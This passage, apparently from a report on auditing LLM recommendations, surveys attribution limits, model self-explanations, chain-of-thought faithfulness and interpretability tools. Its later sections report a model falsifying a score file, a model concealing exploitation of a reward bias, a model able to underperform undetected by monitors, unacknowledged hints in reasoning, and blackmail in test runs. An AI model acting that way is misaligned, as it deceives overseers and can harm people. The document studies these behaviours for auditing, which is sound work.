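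Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear, which means that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would have on its own. The theorem concerns someone who uses the scores to decide between two claims about a model's behaviour near a case, for example that more experience would help or that it would hurt. It states that:

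specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In this example, sensitivity is the chance that the test correctly answers "helps", and specificity is the chance that it correctly answers "hurts", each for the model on which the test does worst. If the test answers "helps" for a helpful increase 80 per cent of the time, it also answers "helps" for a harmful one at least 80 per cent of the time, so it does no better than answering "helps" at random 80 per cent of the time.

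The proof relies on the models being flexible. Bilodeau and colleagues hold a model's behaviour fixed near the case and change it elsewhere. The scores also depend on the distant baseline cases, so this can produce any score. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the case and receive the same score. Neural networks are usually flexible enough for this, but purely linear models are not, and the methods give correct answers for them.

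The theorem covers only the worst case, so the scores might still be informative for models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on small neural networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, which use only the model's behaviour close to the case, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. The researchers did not test language models, but nothing in the result suggests that the scores would be more reliable for a larger and more flexible model.

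Correlated features, such as rating and review count in the headphone catalogue, make the factors even harder to infer. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on neural networks that attribute their own predictions, shows that scores for separate features can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, though scores for whole groups can still work. In the headphone example, an operator could say that rating and review count together are worth 3 points per step, but not how to divide the points between them.

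Different methods also give different scores for the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on eight models and four datasets and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84 per cent had met such disagreements in their daily work, and the study found no principled way in which they resolved them. The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose the assistant picks by rating alone. A method that changes the review count while keeping the rating fixed will give the review count a score of zero, but one that changes both together, because they are correlated in the catalogue, may give it part of the credit.

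### When two models leave the same record

An auditor who avoids attribution scores and looks only at the model's decisions can still face evidence that fits opposite conclusions. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) make this argument about AI agents that receive an update. They imagine two worlds that produce identical test records before the update goes live. The update is safe in one world, but in the other it later harms a rare group of users.

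An auditor who sees only this record must act in the same way in both worlds. Let p be the probability that she approves the update, q the probability that she blocks it, and r the probability that she declines to decide. Approving is wrong in the harmful world, and blocking is wrong in the safe one. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of p and q must be at least:

(1 − r) / 2

If she declines to decide 20 per cent of the time, her chance of error in at least one of the worlds is 40 per cent or more. No analysis of the same record can lower this minimum. She can be sure of avoiding error in both worlds only by never deciding (r = 1).

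The argument also applies to two models that make the same recommendations for every test client but different ones for other clients. If one model never recommends advisers with foreign qualifications to clients who mention an inheritance, and no test client mentioned an inheritance, an auditor would have to give both models the same verdict.

Behera and Payal present this as an application of standard statistical reasoning, and it does not show how often such pairs occur in practice. They built 272 artificial pairs of worlds with identical records, and nine automatic decision rules gave the same answers in both worlds of every pair. They then used a program to monitor actual harm after the update. With 20,000 observations, it reliably told the safe worlds from the harmful ones in all 272 pairs. In a harder test, they varied how rare the affected group was, how far its rate of harm was from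 the permitted limit, and how many outcomes went unrecorded. The program became reliable within 20,000 observations in only four of 18 combinations. New evidence can therefore distinguish the two worlds, but this takes longest when the affected group is small, which is also when the original tests are most likely to have missed that group.

### Narrower questions have answers

None of these results prevents an operator from finding out what happens when it makes a particular change. Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend stating the exact question and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. For one feature, they give the chance of detecting an effect after n evaluations as:

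sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is how far the feature may change, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L is the limit on how steeply the output can rise or fall. If L is 1 and a 5 per cent change in the feature can move the output by 1 per cent, five evaluations have a 92 per cent chance of detecting this. If ten features may change together, the number of evaluations needed rises to roughly 20,000.

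These numbers are too optimistic for a language model. Nobody can guarantee a limit like L for text, because changing one word may change the recommendation. Each evaluation may also require dozens of runs to measure a selection rate. But the contrast between five and 20,000 shows how much less testing an operator needs when asking about one feature at a time.

The wealth-management firm asked earlier whether changing a client's age from 61 to 35 changes the recommended adviser. That question is manageable in this sense, since the firm can answer it for last year's client profiles without knowing every other factor. The firm cannot show in the same way that its list of factors is complete, because that claim covers every change nobody has tried.

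An operator can also measure how well its explanation predicts the model's picks. If the explanation predicts the pick correctly for all of 1,000 randomly drawn real requests, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that it fails for fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar requests. This holds even if the explanation is wrong about what the model computes. If "picks by rating" and "picks by reviews" disagree on only two requests in 1,000, an operator that wants to forecast sales can use either. A seller whose new headphones have 4.9 stars and 12 reviews needs to know which explanation is right, and can find out only from a test that includes a product like hers.

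## Asking the model for its reasons

An operator that wants to know why its assistant recommended a particular adviser can ask it. The answer usually sounds sensible, and getting it takes one request, while a choice experiment may take thousands. But a model produces an explanation the same way it produces a recommendation, by writing one token after another. If it has already named an adviser, that name is part of the text it continues, so it will tend to write reasons that suit the name, much as a person could if they had to defend someone else's choice.

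The reason the model gives may still be correct, but the operator has to test it against the model's behaviour to find out. If the model writes that it chose an adviser because of the client's age, it should often choose a different one when the age changes. Reading the explanation is not enough. In the earlier loan example, the model gave debt as its reason for rejecting the application, but approved it when only the applicant's religion was different.

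### Turning a reason into a test

Pawar and colleagues used the BNY set-up to ask models for their reasons. For each of 100 clients, a model chose an adviser and named, in order of importance, the three of the 18 profile fields that had most influenced its choice. The researchers count eight models, but four are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort, so GPT-5.4 makes up half of every average. The other four are Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

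The models had to choose their top three reasons from a fixed list of field names. When the researchers repeated a question, about 24 per cent of these reasons changed, compared with about 93 per cent when the models could use their own words. The fixed list made the reasons easier to test, though a model can also consistently repeat a wrong reason.

The researchers then gave each field two scores. The necessity score is how often the recommendation changes when only that field changes:

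PN(f) = (1/n) Σ 1[M(x₋f) ≠ y]

Here y is the adviser the model originally chose, x₋f is the profile with field f changed, and M(x₋f) is the model's choice for that profile. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over n valid trials, normally three.

The sufficiency score is how often the recommendation stays the same when the model knows only that field:

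PS(f) = (1/n) Σ 1[M(x₊f) = y]

In x₊f, field f keeps its value and the other 17 read "[UNKNOWN]". The model still sees all 13 advisers.

Suppose the profile of the 61-year-old business owner from earlier gives age in six bands, and hers is the fifth. To measure necessity, the researchers replace her band with the one equally far from the other end of the list, which is the second, say 25 to 34. If the model picks a different adviser in two of three trials, the necessity score of age is 2/3, or 0.67. To measure sufficiency, the researchers restore her age and hide everything else. If the model picks the original adviser in one of three trials, the sufficiency score is 1/3, or 0.33.

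A field can score high on one measure and low on the other. Suppose the profile gives the client's occupation as "company founder" and, in another field, also says the client owns a business. Changing either field alone may not change the recommendation, because the other still points to the same adviser. Both fields then have a necessity score of 0, although either might be enough to produce the recommendation. In the adviser task, the two scores ranked a model's three cited fields quite differently, with average correlations between 0.18 and 0.35 depending on the model.

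The necessity score also depends on the replacement value. In a side test on two Claude models, the field cited first had an average score of 0.573 when the researchers replaced its value with a very different one, and 0.412 when they used a similar one. Their rule for choosing a very different value doesn't always produce one. It changes a priority of 10 on a ten-point scale to 1, but a priority of 5 to 6, so a field can get a low score simply because the client's value was near the middle of the scale.

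### What the models left out

The researchers compared the order of each model's three reasons with the order of their scores. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, averages 0 for unrelated orders and is −1 for reversed orders. With three items and no ties, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5. The average correlation was 0.349 for necessity and 0.354 for sufficiency, so the order of the reasons gave some information about their scores, but an operator could not rely on it for an individual client.

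The models also often left out fields that mattered more than some they named. In 57.6 per cent of adviser responses, at least one uncited field had a higher necessity score than the weakest cited field, and the figure for sufficiency was 58.1 per cent. On average, the strongest uncited field had a necessity score of 0.698, compared with 0.731 for the field cited first and 0.482 for the field cited third.

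These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. They compare the highest-scoring of 15 uncited fields with the lowest-scoring of three cited ones, and each score rests on only three trials. If chance alone changed the recommendation in 10 per cent of trials, at least one of 15 irrelevant fields would almost certainly score above zero. The highest score would average about 0.45, which is too low to explain the reported average of 0.698. The researchers used a temperature of 0, which should keep such chance changes rare, but their formula does not subtract any that remain.

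More reasoning helped with one part of the task. The table shows GPT-5.4's results in the adviser test.

| Reasoning effort | Responses that left out a more sufficient field | Order of reasons against necessity | Order of reasons against sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| Low | 60% | 0.428 | 0.515 |
| Medium | 48% | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| High | 40% | 0.353 | 0.498 |

With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 left out fewer of the fields that would have been enough to produce its recommendation. The order of its reasons improved from no reasoning to low effort, but not consistently after that. Prompts that told models to imagine changing each field, or to criticise and revise their first explanation, did not consistently bring the order of their reasons closer to the necessity scores.

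### Better on average than case by case

The models' stated reasons matched the test results much better when the researchers combined all the clients. How often models cited each of the 18 fields correlated with the field's average scores, at 0.903 for necessity and 0.808 for sufficiency. Financial goals, age and investible assets stood out in both the citations and the tests.

A firm could therefore learn a good deal about which client details usually matter by collecting the model's reasons over many clients. But those reasons could be right on average without explaining individual recommendations. A model that named financial goals, age and assets for every client would describe the average well and be wrong whenever something else decided the recommendation. The models' explanations were rather alike. When two models cited some of the same fields, they usually put them in a similar order,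 with an average agreement of 0.873. Pawar and colleagues warn that models can agree on their reasons even when those reasons don't match their behaviour.

Citation counts were less reliable in the researchers' other task, where the same models rated how risky a prompt was. Their correlation with necessity fell to 0.690. Models most often cited attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules, but requests for harmful help and for illegal advice both had more effect on the ratings. An operator who went by the citations would have misjudged which risks most affected the ratings.

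### Models trained to hold known weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) chose a set of weights and trained models to use them, just as Liu and Yang planted flaws in the stroke models.

They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as natural light and ceiling height. The researchers drew a weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute at random. The character always preferred the option with the higher total:

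score(o) = Σ ω(i) × o(i)

Here ω(i) is the weight of attribute i, and o(i) is the option's scaled value on that attribute. Suppose Macbeth gives light a weight of +60 and ceiling height a weight of −30, and two flats are equal in everything else. The first flat has values of 0.9 for light and 0.8 for height, so it scores 54 − 24 = 30. The second has 0.5 for light and 0.1 for height, so it scores 30 − 3 = 27, and he chooses the first.

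The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 such choices per character without showing them the weights. They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Versions without this training gave answers that were almost unrelated to the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about flats cannot explain the result.

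At a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the learned weights. The researchers then trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters and asked them about the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result the researchers know of for people, about 0.80.

This training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not taught the models. For GPT-4o, the correlation between reported weights and the weights implied by its choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This test is closer to an operator's situation, but it provides weaker evidence of self-knowledge. The models had to guess what each new character would like, and common sense could have guided both the choices and the reported weights. The training might have taught them to express those guesses as numbers more accurately.

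Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models inspect their own computation. Learning to prefer low ceilings may also teach a model to describe itself as preferring them. An operator need not care how this works if the reports are accurate, but the operator would have to check them on its own task. The two models are old. An operator can also train a model this way only if the provider allows it or publishes the parameters.

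### Do reasons help predict the next decision?

An incomplete explanation may still help someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave, and had them explain each answer. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two features, once with the explanation and once without it.

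The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes. If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, and accuracy rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

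To test whether the explanations helped only by setting out which facts any sensible model would consider, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for models in the GPT-5 family and from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent for Claude 4.5 models. It fell in every family, so a model's own explanation does contain some extra information, but another model's explanation provides about nine-tenths of the benefit.

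In roughly 6 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model that gave the explanation, the explanation misled all five of the models making predictions. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although a reader who relied on the stated principle would have expected it to drive on again.

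That example involves gender, but when models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the second case differed in education or occupation. Changes in sex, race or age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use complicated, relevant facts. This is compatible with the hidden effects of ethnicity and religion described in the previous section, which changed only a few per cent of decisions, because an average over thousands of predictions can easily miss effects that small.

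The gain also varied by subject, from 6 per cent for moral dilemmas to 43 per cent for diabetes. An operator whose assistant chooses among 13 advisers cannot assume that the assistant's explanations will help as much as they do with yes-or-no questions. The researchers also did not test free-text recommendations.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

A client might ask what would have led to a different recommendation. The model could reply that it would have named someone else if she had been under 50. This is a self-generated counterfactual, which the operator can easily test by changing her age to 49 and sending the profile again in a new conversation.

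Some of the same researchers had tested such answers the year before in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). They gave seven models simple prediction tasks with two to four features, such as predicting whether a house costs more than $1.5 million from its floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could collect a model's answer to every one, find the smallest change that would reverse each prediction, and compare it with the change the model proposed.

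When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, the models' proposals usually worked, including 97 per cent of those for the income task. But the models found the smallest such change in only about 3 per cent of cases across all tasks. When asked how a house would have to differ to cost more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46 per cent of the time. That change reverses the prediction but does not show where the threshold lies.

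When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models made edits that were too small. Only 36 per cent of their proposals for the income task reversed the prediction, and across all tasks they found the exact answer about 15 per cent of the time. The reasoning models could measure the distance between two inputs almost perfectly, so trouble measuring distance does not explain their failures. Random variation does not explain the failures either, because when the researchers reworded one model's task in 50 ways, 91 per cent of its failed proposals failed with every wording.

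The more likely cause is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning texts that the researchers read, one model never checked whether the changed input would alter its own prediction. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 per cent. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training does little to encourage this skill. Plunkett and colleagues improved models' reports through training, which suggests that the weakness may be partly correctable, although they tested a different kind of report.

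The more recent *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten open models could rewrite film reviews and other short texts so that their own classification would change. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size, and usually kept most of the text. These results look better than the earlier ones, but they don't show whether a model knows how much the meaning has to change. Replacing "terrible" with "great" changes only one word of a review but reverses its verdict, so a model can do this without knowing how mild the criticism would have to be before its classification changed. In the house-price task, the researchers could measure whether a model knew the smallest change needed.

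Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a more careful-looking explanation can be less accurate. In one version of the test, the model identified the main reasons for its classification, then edited those parts of the input. The edits became smaller and closer to what human readers considered important, but they changed the model's classification less often. An operator who judged the edits by how reasonable they looked would have preferred the worse method. The ten models tested came from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, so the success rates may not apply to current products.

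An untested counterfactual can be worse than none for a client deciding whether to appeal. If the model wrongly claims that another $10,000 in assets would have changed the result, she may spend a year saving that amount and get the same result.

### The form of the question

An operator may also ask a model about its general priorities, such as whether rating matters more than price. The answer depends partly on which replies the question allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed this with 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They asked each model to compare the values in the abstract, then ranked the values by the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas.

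When the models had to choose one value or the other in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, it was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the researchers allowed "equal" and "depends" as answers to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking. When they allowed these answers in the dilemmas too, many models used them so often that the correlations fell to around zero or below.

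None of these figures is simply the right one, because a forced choice produces a ranking even if the model has no stable preference, while a question that allows "depends" may leave too few clear answers to rank. The study concerns moral values, but an operator that asks a model whether price or rating matters more would face the same difficulty. The shopping experiments showed that the answer depends on the request, which a forced choice hides.

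An operator can put a model's stated priorities into the system prompt and tell the model to follow them. When Mahajan and colleagues tried this with the 16 values, it seldom brought the models' choices closer to the stated ranking, and for Claude models it consistently made the match worse.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer. This may be better evidence than a later explanation, because the answer depends on all the text before it, including the reasoning. But the model can still use the rest of the input directly, so a product's position in the list can influence the choice even if the reasoning never mentions it.

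In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influences their answers by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Longer reasoning was not a sign of honesty, since reasoning that left out the hint was often longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

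Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 40 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge it more often.

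How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. On average, they acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79 per cent of cases, the professor's opinion in 54 per cent and their own supposed earlier answer in 36 per cent. A professor's opinion is similar to the "recommended by experts" line that swayed shopping models, so an operator should not expect the reasoning text to mention such influences reliably. Young also tried moving the hinted answer to the top of the list, but this changed too few answers to show how often models acknowledge the effect of position.

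In a rough keyword count, about 88 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but they may also have left out most of their reasoning, including the hint, simply because they had been told to select an answer. Either way, an operator who can read the reasoning may learn about factors that a customer who sees only the answer will miss.

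The percentages also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for set phrases counted the hint as acknowledged in 74 per cent of them. Adding a panel of three language models for the unclear cases raised this to 83 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, accepted 70 per cent.

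The gap was widest for the professor hint, at 97 per cent with the panel and 54 per cent with Sonnet. A model might write that the professor favours C, work through the problem, and conclude that C is right on other grounds. The panel's method counts this as an acknowledgement because the text mentions the professor, while Sonnet's stricter method does not, because the text gives the other grounds as the reason. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models by the panel's count and seventh by Sonnet's. Comparing percentages from different studies therefore shows little unless the studies used the same method.

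Methods that avoid such judgements can also give wrong results. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes several measures of faithfulness based on how the answer changes when parts of the text become unavailable to the model. The researchers tested them on two models, one of which they already knew to be more faithful. A measure based on removing the chain of thought ranked the less faithful model higher.

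The newest models' chains of thought may be harder to use as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading its chain of thought was less able to detect behaviour that matters. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it.

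OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary text and judged it better aligned overall than its predecessor. The tests did not cover product recommendations, where nobody has asked the model to hide anything. Still, they show that an operator cannot assume reasoning texts will become more informative as models improve.

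A change in model design could reduce the evidence further. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the text through the same layers several times before producing the next token, so a model can do more of its work without writing it down. The experts Fortune quotes were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody can read a model's reasoning steps.

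### Why the results seem to disagree

These studies differ on whether stated reasons look useful or unreliable, partly because they set different standards. Suppose an assistant recommends an adviser and explains that she works with business owners. The assistant would choose someone else two times out of three if the client did not own a business, and every time if the adviser moved from the top of the list to the bottom.

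The explanation names a factor that affects the recommendation and would help an observer predict the recommendation for the next business owner, so it is good by the standard that Mayne, Kang and colleagues used. It would fail a test like Young's, in which the researcher already knows that position affected the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it. It would also fail if the operator wanted to know the strongest factor. These verdicts are compatible because each concerns a different use of the explanation.

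The tasks also differ. Predicting a yes or no is easier than predicting one of 13 advisers. A model that names three factors leaves out only one when choosing from four risks, but 15 when choosing from 18 client fields. Plunkett and colleagues asked about weights that applied to many decisions, which resembles the average over clients, where the BNY models also did well. The models did badly on the counterfactual tests, which asked for the exact point at which one decision would change.

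Stated reasons are most useful to an operator as suggestions for what to test. In the BNY design, checking the necessity of three named fields for one client takes nine requests, while scoring all 18 fields on both measures takes 108. The nine requests can show that a named factor matters, but not that the model named every important factor. The BNY prompt allowed only client fields as reasons, so a model could not have named an adviser's biography or place in the list, even if one of them had decided the case.

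## Looking inside the model

The methods described so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Providers and anyone running an open model have white-box access, so they can also study the computation in between. Other operators depend on what the provider chooses to investigate and publish.

For each token it reads, the model holds a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them. Each layer updates this list, and after the last layer the model converts the result into scores for possible next tokens. Anything in a client's profile that affects the recommendation must therefore affect the activations first. But the numbers have no labels, and a single number usually helps to represent many things, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed combinations of the numbers. If the value along a direction is high when the model reads about older clients and low when it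 reads about younger ones, that direction carries information about age.

### The main methods

A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to read one chosen fact from the activations. The wealth-management firm could record the activations for several thousand clients and fit a formula that predicts their ages. If the formula also works on new clients, those activations contain information about age, though the model may not use it to choose an adviser. Researchers will also miss any information they don't fit a probe to detect.

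A sparse autoencoder can turn up things nobody was looking for. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here h is the activation, each d is the direction of a feature, and each a is how active that feature is. For any one token, almost all the a's are zero. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. If a feature labelled "formal writing" were active whenever the model read the biography of the adviser it later picked, the firm would have a new factor to test.

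To find out whether something in the activations matters, researchers change it and see how the output changes. In patching, they copy part of the activations from one run into another. In steering, they add or remove some amount of a direction in the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes Claude completing a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude normally answers 8. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. The prompt names neither animal, so Claude must have worked out "spider" as an intermediate step and used it. The firm could likewise replace "business owner" in the activations and see whether the recommended adviser changes.

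An attribution graph traces a route from input to output for a single request. It links features according to how much each contributed to the next. In the adviser example, it might link the word "founder" to a feature for business ownership, and that feature to an adviser's name. The graph leaves out whatever the dictionary of features doesn't capture, and it approximates the links as linear.

Researchers have also trained models to describe activations in sentences. Unlike a list of features, a sentence can express a relationship, such as an adviser being too junior for a client. But a language model writes the description, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) warns that it may contain claims with no basis in the activations.

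### Hiring decisions with a realistic prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied an internal edit to models deciding whether to interview applicants for IT jobs, a decision much like a recommendation. They varied the name and pronouns on each of more than 100 real résumés to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a statement of principles several paragraphs long.

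With a bare prompt, the applicant's apparent race made little difference. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and text from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to interview Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White applicants with the same résumés. Women also had an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one. Meta's page included passages about diversity, but the gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted them.

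The effects of the four instructions varied by model. With the short legal reminder, GPT-4o's race gap was 1.3 points, its smallest under any of the four, while Claude's was 11.3 points, its largest. An operator that chose this reminder because it worked best for GPT-4o, then kept it after switching to Claude, would have been using the worst of the four instructions for Claude.

The format of the answer also affected the race gaps. When the researchers asked the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for brief reasoning before its decision, the gaps were only 0 to 4 points. When they also told it to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, the gaps rose to between 5 and 8 points. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender, much as in the loan decisions described earlier.

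### Editing the activations

An operator could run all of these tests without access to the model's parameters. The internal edit requires that access, so Karvonen and Marks applied it only to four open models.

They first recorded each model's activations on a separate set of invented texts, in which the race and gender of the person described varied. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for one group from the average for the other and rescaled the result. This gave them a direction u for race and another for gender. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. When the model later read a résumé, they moved every activation to that midpoint:

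h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

The term h·u is the activation's position along the direction. Suppose the texts about White people average 1 and those about Black people average 3, so b is 2. The edit moves both an activation at 2.8 and one at 1.3 to 2. The model can no longer distinguish the two applicants along this direction, and the rest of each activation stays the same.

The table shows the race gap in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean that Black applicants had the advantage.

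| Model | Bare prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

The edit clearly worked better than the instructions, but it looks slightly better in the averages than it was, because gaps in opposite directions partly cancel out. After the edit, Mistral favoured White applicants by 3.2 points with one instruction and Black applicants by 1.8 points with another. The largest remaining gap with a single instruction was 5.4 points in favour of women, in Gemma 3 12B. With so few résumés, some of these gaps may be due to chance.

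The edit also evidently changed more in Gemma 3 12B than the influence of race and gender. The model's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5 to 67 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain this rise, because the new rate is higher than the model's earlier rates for both Black applicants (about 59 per cent) and White applicants (about 48 per cent). Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, also fell by 3.7 points, while the other three models lost 1.1 points or less.

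Another of their tests shows what internal access can add to an experiment. The researchers removed the names from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, where most students are not Black. Mistral and Gemma 3 12B each favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. As with the effect of fluent Spanish described earlier, it is unclear from the outside whether the models were responding to the colleges themselves or to the race they suggested.

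Karvonen and Marks then applied the same edit, built without any information about colleges. The gap disappeared, and the applicants from Georgetown and Emory now had a small advantage of 1.0 point with Mistral and 2.1 with Gemma. This suggests, but does not prove, that the colleges had mattered largely because they signaled race. The direction may also carry other differences between the two groups of texts. But it would be hard to separate the two explanations by experimenting on inputs alone, because nobody can change which race a college's name suggests while keeping the college the same.

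The researchers were less successful at predicting bias from a model's internals. They examined whether features related to race and gender influenced its decisions with the bare prompt, before any gap was visible. These features seemed more common in the models that later showed larger gaps, but the researchers had only a few models and many ways to analyse them. They could not consistently predict which instructions would fail, so an operator would still have had to test the realistic prompt.

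### Words in the activations

Gurnee and colleagues, whose work Anthropic published in July 2026, developed a method that could suggest factors nobody has thought of. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of words that it makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text. It does this in two steps:

J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(layer)

word scores = W · norm(J · h(layer))

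The derivative measures how much a small change in the activations at one layer shifts those at the last layer. The researchers average it over 1,000 texts, so J reflects an activation's usual effect rather than its effect in one text. W is the table of parameters that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores, and "norm" is a rescaling step.

They tried the lens on a model that other researchers had trained to have hidden preferences, such as recommending bottled water and adding chocolate to recipes. The model had learned that the system that rated its answers was biased towards these things, and it had also learned to conceal that it was exploiting the bias. Just before it answered, "reward" and "bias" often appeared among the lens's top 25 words, even for a question like "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a version of the model without this training.

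This is promising for an auditor, because no customer's question had mentioned a bias. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew what the model had learned when they counted these two words. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to pick them out from ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant". The words also do not identify the favoured products, so the auditor would still have needed an experiment to discover that the bottled water was one of them.

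Anthropic has also used the lens on its own models. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead typed false values into the score file. While the model was typing them, the lens showed the word "manipulation". In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed the directions for such words.

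The blackmail result also matters for choice experiments. If a model can recognise an invented scenario and behave differently because of it, it might do the same when choosing among invented advisers. Nobody has shown that this happens with recommendations, and a blackmail scenario is much more obviously a test. Still, the possibility is a reason for operators to make their test cases look like real ones.

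The lens shows only a small part of the calculation. Typically about 25 of its word directions are active at a time, and they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. Changing a fact through the lens also may not affect every way the model uses that fact. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude read a Spanish passage and researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

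Some factors may affect recommendations the way Spanish affected the continued passage. When the researchers removed the strongest word directions, Claude still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Picking the product with the most reviews might be similarly simple. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks depend on these directions, so a factor's absence from the list of words is weak evidence that it has no influence.

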